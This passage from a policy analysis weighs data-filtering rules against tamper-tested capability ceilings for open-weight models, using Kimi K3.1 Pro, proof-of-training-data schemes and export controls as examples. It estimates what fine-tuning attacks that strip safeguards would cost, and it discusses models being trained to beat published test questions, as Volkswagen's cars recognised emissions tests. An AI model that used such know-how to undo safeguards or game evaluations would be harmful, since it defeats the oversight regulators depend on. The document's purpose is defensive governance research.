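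A cap could also delay the release of models that exceed it instead of banning release permanently. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because people might misuse it. The company first had selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A delay gives defenders time to prepare. It also lets the developer watch how people misuse a hosted version while still able to withdraw it.

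## Which rule a regulator could enforce

Tamper resistance and enforceability are separate properties. A model's tamper resistance depends on how large a tampering budget its safeguard withstands. A rule is enforceable only if an authority can find out whether a developer has complied and act on a breach before the weights are public. A requirement that models refuse questions about pathogens would be very easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to ask the questions, but anyone could remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Filtering training data slows retraining better than other tested safeguards, but it is harder to enforce because an inspector can't tell from the finished weights what the developer filtered out.

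### Rules about methods and rules about results

Regulators of buildings, cars and factories have faced the same choice for decades. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that prescribing a method works best when firms are similar, and that requiring a result works best when the regulator can measure it at a reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, they suggest requiring each firm to write and follow its own plan for managing risk. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 mostly work this way.

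Rules about results have failed before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance standards. Builders then used cladding and framing that nobody had shown would stay dry for decades, and thousands of houses leaked and rotted.

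A capability ceiling has some protection against Volkswagen's trick, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it in ways the developer did not expect. It is more exposed to New Zealand's problem, because testers can measure a model's WMDP-Bio score before release but not whether the model will help somebody cause harm five years later.

A rule that prescribes a method can also forbid a better one. Roland and colleagues' method deletes part of the network before release, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. A strict filtering requirement would ban both this method and the one in *DETER*, because both first train the model on the hazardous text.

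### What an inspector of filters could see

If a regulator required developers to filter hazardous biology out of their training data, an inspector could ask for the filter, including any keyword list and the score at which it discards a document. The inspector could also ask what share of documents the filter removed, sample what it kept, and demand evidence that the developer trained the model on the filtered text.

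The filter is the easiest part to examine, because the inspector can run it on documents that experts have already labelled. But a good result can mislead. The classifier that did worse than no filter on Chen and colleagues' real training data would have passed such a test.

The share of pretraining documents a filter removes is almost useless as a measure of its quality. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about nine times as many documents as their version with a classifier, yet before tampering the two resulting models scored almost the same on the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions. A rule requiring filters to remove at least, say, 5% of documents would have ruled out the lighter filter for no gain on that test.

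Random samples don't work well either, because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a filtered corpus of 400 million documents still contains one hazardous document in every 10,000. That is 40,000 hazardous documents, more than the roughly 24,000 papers used in the main fine-tuning attack on the filtered models. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would find one on average, and would find none 37% of the time. Running a second filter over the whole corpus and reading only what it flagged would work far better, but the inspector would need access to the whole corpus.

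Even full access would not prove that the developer used that corpus. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call the missing piece a "proof-of-training-data", meaning a procedure by which a developer can convince an inspector that certain data produced certain weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how this could work without showing the inspector the raw data:

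1. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and reports a digital fingerprint of each, and of the data. Changing a file later would change its fingerprint.
2. For the inspection, the developer loads the originals onto a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside.
3. Those chips check the fingerprints and retrain short stretches of the model, to see whether the declared data leads from one saved copy to the next.
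4. They then run programs that check the training record against the agreed rules, and the inspector receives the results.

One of those programs could be the regulator's own filter. Choi and colleagues add a way for developers to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which limits their ability to fabricate a record afterwards. They also use the fact that a model temporarily fits text it has just seen unusually well to let an inspector test whether a given document was in a given stretch of training. Their checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

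*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues requires developers to disclose their data, weights and code, and does not cover training where the data isn't fully known in advance, such as reinforcement learning. A filtering requirement would also need a way to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset, which the survey lists as an unsolved problem. Repeating a stretch of training reproduces the original weights only approximately, so a small amount of undeclared text might go unnoticed.

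### Text that enters after the filter

A developer could carefully filter a subject out of its pretraining data and still teach it to the model later. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their model, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of the documents in the last phase, a slightly higher share than in the main phase. Reinforcement learning adds tasks as well as text, and it is not obvious how a document filter could be applied to a task in which the model practises breaking into a program.

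Synthetic text is another way around the rule, because many developers now train partly on text written by other models. If one of those models learned virology, its explanations can contain the same facts in different words. A filter would catch much of this text if the developer applied it, but an inspector first has to know that the text exists. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form how they used other models to train their own, whether through synthetic data, distillation or AI feedback.

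Some developers build on another developer's model and cannot filter the data it was pretrained on. In June 2026, for example, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the American law and security publication Lawfare. A filtering requirement would have to either exempt such developers, which would leave a loophole, or limit them to starting from models whose filtering somebody has verified.

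### How little developers disclose

Public documents would give an inspector very little to start from. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and about three-quarters had some field about safety. The cards of 256 models mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information, but a mention can be a single line. They found that safety sections often give general warnings without describing any testing by the developer. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

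According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Alibaba states in its technical report on Wan 2.1, a video generation model, that it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate, but it gives no further details. The study takes later misuse of the Wan models as a sign that the filtering was insufficient. It also gives a more encouraging example from three generations of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where filtering sexual content was associated with less use of the models to produce it. In both cases the evidence came from how people used the released models, and outsiders could not inspect the filters.

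Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because someone who wanted to undo a good biology filter could train the model on the text it removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but not their filtered pretraining dataset. A developer could still show that material to a regulator in confidence, and could publish the filter's accuracy and the stages of training it covered without helping anyone undo the filtering.

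### What too much filtering costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising for open-weight models but lists three difficulties with filtering large datasets: high costs, errors, and damage to data quality. The errors are probably a bigger concern than the computing cost, since most of what O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discarded was probably harmless.

A filtering requirement would make over-filtering worse if inspectors looked only for hazardous text that a filter had missed. A company would then have a strong incentive to discard whole journals. Scores on general benchmarks would barely change, but a vaccine laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would notice the loss. Rathi and Radford intended their filtered models to answer health questions poorly, but a careless biology filter could do similar damage to related subjects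 by accident.

A regulator could limit the damage by also setting a minimum score on harmless biology. That would be another test of results, and a regulator already running such tests has less reason to prescribe the filter. A ceiling gives the developer a commercial reason to remove as little as it can while still passing.

### Running a ceiling test

Testers need a model's weights to run a ceiling test. A developer about to publish those weights gives up little by sharing them with testers a few weeks early, so this access is much easier to arrange than access to training data, which most developers never intend to share.

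Governments have already tested one Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, before its developer, Moonshot, published the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It also reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. TechInformed adds that the agencies could run only selected tests because of how K3 was hosted, and that their overall estimate rested on a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error. A tampering test would need closer cooperation, because the testers would have to retrain the weights themselves.

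Computing power would not be a serious obstacle to fine-tuning even the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Fine-tuning it on the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. On H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, that would take about 130 chip-hours, or $530 at $4 an hour. The real bill might be several times higher, because models this large are hard to train efficiently. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 70 chips.

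Trying 360 combinations of attack and settings, as Hossain and colleagues did in TamperBench, would cost about $190,000 in computing if each run were as large as this one. A government institute could afford that for the handful of frontier models each year. Skilled staff and a vetted collection of hazardous papers would be harder to get.

The verdict also has to be repeatable, or developers will challenge it. When Qi and colleagues reran the attacks on TAR, scores varied so much that a regulator would have to fix the number of runs in advance. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If the 868 cleaned-up WMDP-Bio questions are a sample of all the questions experts might have written, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about three points either way. A regulator could treat results that close to the ceiling as undecided and require a second test with fresh questions.

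If a regulator publishes the fresh questions and the papers, a developer can train its model to do badly on them in particular. Keeping them secret is unfair to a developer that fails, because it can't check the result. The regulator could reasonably compromise by publishing the method and budget, keeping the questions secret, and having a second accredited laboratory repeat the test on appeal.

### What a failed test could lead to

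One advantage of the filtering requirement is that it can be checked earlier. If an inspector finds a weak filter before pretraining, the developer can fix it cheaply. A ceiling test comes after the developer has paid for the training, and if the model fails because of what it learned in pretraining, there is no quick fix, since unlearning does not survive tampering. The developer could filter the data and train again, which for gpt-oss-120b would have meant spending roughly another $4.2 million on computing. It could also keep the model on its own servers, or delay releasing the weights until other open-weight models had caught up. The regulator would be under heavy pressure to pass a nearly finished flagship model. Developers could reduce the risk of a late failure by running the test on partly trained versions.

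No law in the EU, California or New York makes a developer wait for a government test before it publishes weights. Without that wait, a regulator can respond to a failed test only by fining the developer, demanding changes to the next model and asking for copies to be removed. A ceiling would be fully enforceable only if the developer had to submit the weights, wait a fixed time and withhold them if the model failed.

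Publishing the weights does help enforcement in one way, because any university or rival company can then repeat the test. Repeat tests would probably expose a developer that rigged its results or a testing laboratory that did careless work.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most prominent filtering claim of 2026 is about Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Baptista (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

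Maier (2026) describes Moonshot's announcement more fully in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training (the stage between pretraining and final tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It made cuts at both stages, presumably leaving Kimi K3's original pretraining unchanged.

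Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the model chooses. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin. The later training would have added 57 points without the cuts, which reduced that gain by about a sixth.

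Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which is a rare one. It shows that whether a model complies depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Moonshot would probably satisfy a requirement to filter hacking data from later training, although the released model still solves four-fifths of the tasks. That model would fail an absolute ceiling of 50% but easily pass a relative one, because Constantin reports that Moonshot scored a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. If the rule allowed five points above the best existing open model, even the unfiltered version would have passed, by 0.2 points.

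TechNode reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since early November. Outsiders can now run hacking tests on the released model and retrain it to see how quickly its score rises. They can't check the 90.5% score, because that requires the uncut version and Moonshot's private test. They also can't see what Moonshot removed, and NVIDIA notes in its documentation for Kimi K3 that the model's pretraining datasets are undisclosed. Both of Moonshot's scores describe models as the company trained them, so neither measures how much of the missing 9.5 points somebody could restore by fine-tuning. Restoring all of them would raise the score only to about 90%, and an attacker might well find 81% sufficient.

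### Combining a filter with a ceiling

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai comes closest to a published combination. Tse and colleagues include data filtering among the measures for developers and also want the capability levels that trigger action before release to be set more conservatively for open-weight models, because released weights lack the safeguards and access limits that reduce some of the risk from a hosted model. They don't specify how good a filter must be.

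Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" on which developers would state which other models and data influenced their model and how it behaved in safety tests. The card would give an inspector a written claim about synthetic text to check, though it would not prove that a filter worked. A regulator could also punish a developer more easily for a false statement than for saying nothing.

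A regulator could combine the two kinds of rule, as many building codes do. These codes set a required result and also list methods that officials accept as meeting it, so a small builder can follow the standard design while an engineer with a new idea has to prove that it works. A regulator could treat filtering as an accepted method. Developers well below the frontier could apply a standard filter at every stage of training, declare their synthetic data and take only a short tampering test. Any developer that preferred another method, and every developer at the frontier, would take the full test.

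For this to be safe, the ceiling would have to take priority. If a properly filtered frontier model exceeded it after tampering, the developer could not use the filter to justify releasing the weights. Otherwise the approved method would allow the release of models that had learned the subject from text the filter missed. The regulator would also have to update the standard filter as research progressed, because developers can't rely on a filter for nearly as long as the decades that builders can rely on a design.

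### Licences, hosting sites and export controls

Some developers try to control how their models are used after release through acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues found such policies for only 21.2% of the 500 models. More than 61% used permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights and leave little legal room to restrict use. Even where a policy is binding, the developer usually can't see who is breaking it.

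Hosting sites are a more practical place to intervene because most people get open-weight models from a few large repositories. Those sites could require a tampering-test result before listing a frontier model, or remove copies whose safeguards someone has stripped. This would make dangerous versions harder to find, although anyone who already had a copy could share it elsewhere. Lawfare reports discussion in the United States of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions a possibility. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Liability tied to a test score would also cover equally capable American models, which liability based on a model's origin would miss.

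Export controls work best on things a government can still stop. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can reduce the risks only at the right chokepoints. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as available across borders.

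Just Security, another American legal publication, argues that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, and would reduce American innovation and influence. It argues instead for matching the form of release to each model's risk, an approach close to a capability ceiling. Controls on the chips needed for training apply earlier in the process, but they are porous too. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports.

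China is better placed than any Western government to stop a Chinese release. Baptista reports that China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. But the draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports, AsiaOne reported that month. It is therefore uncertain whether the rules would ever stop the release of a general model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is good at hacking largely because it is good at programming.

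When a developer is beyond a regulator's reach, a capability ceiling is easier to enforce than a data-filtering requirement. An authority in London or Brussels cannot inspect the training data of a company that refuses to cooperate, so it could not enforce a filtering requirement. But it can download the company's published model on the day of release and run the full tampering test without anyone's permission. If the model fails, the authority can tell hosting sites, cloud companies and public bodies in its territory to stop supplying or using it, and can add the score to the baseline for later releases.
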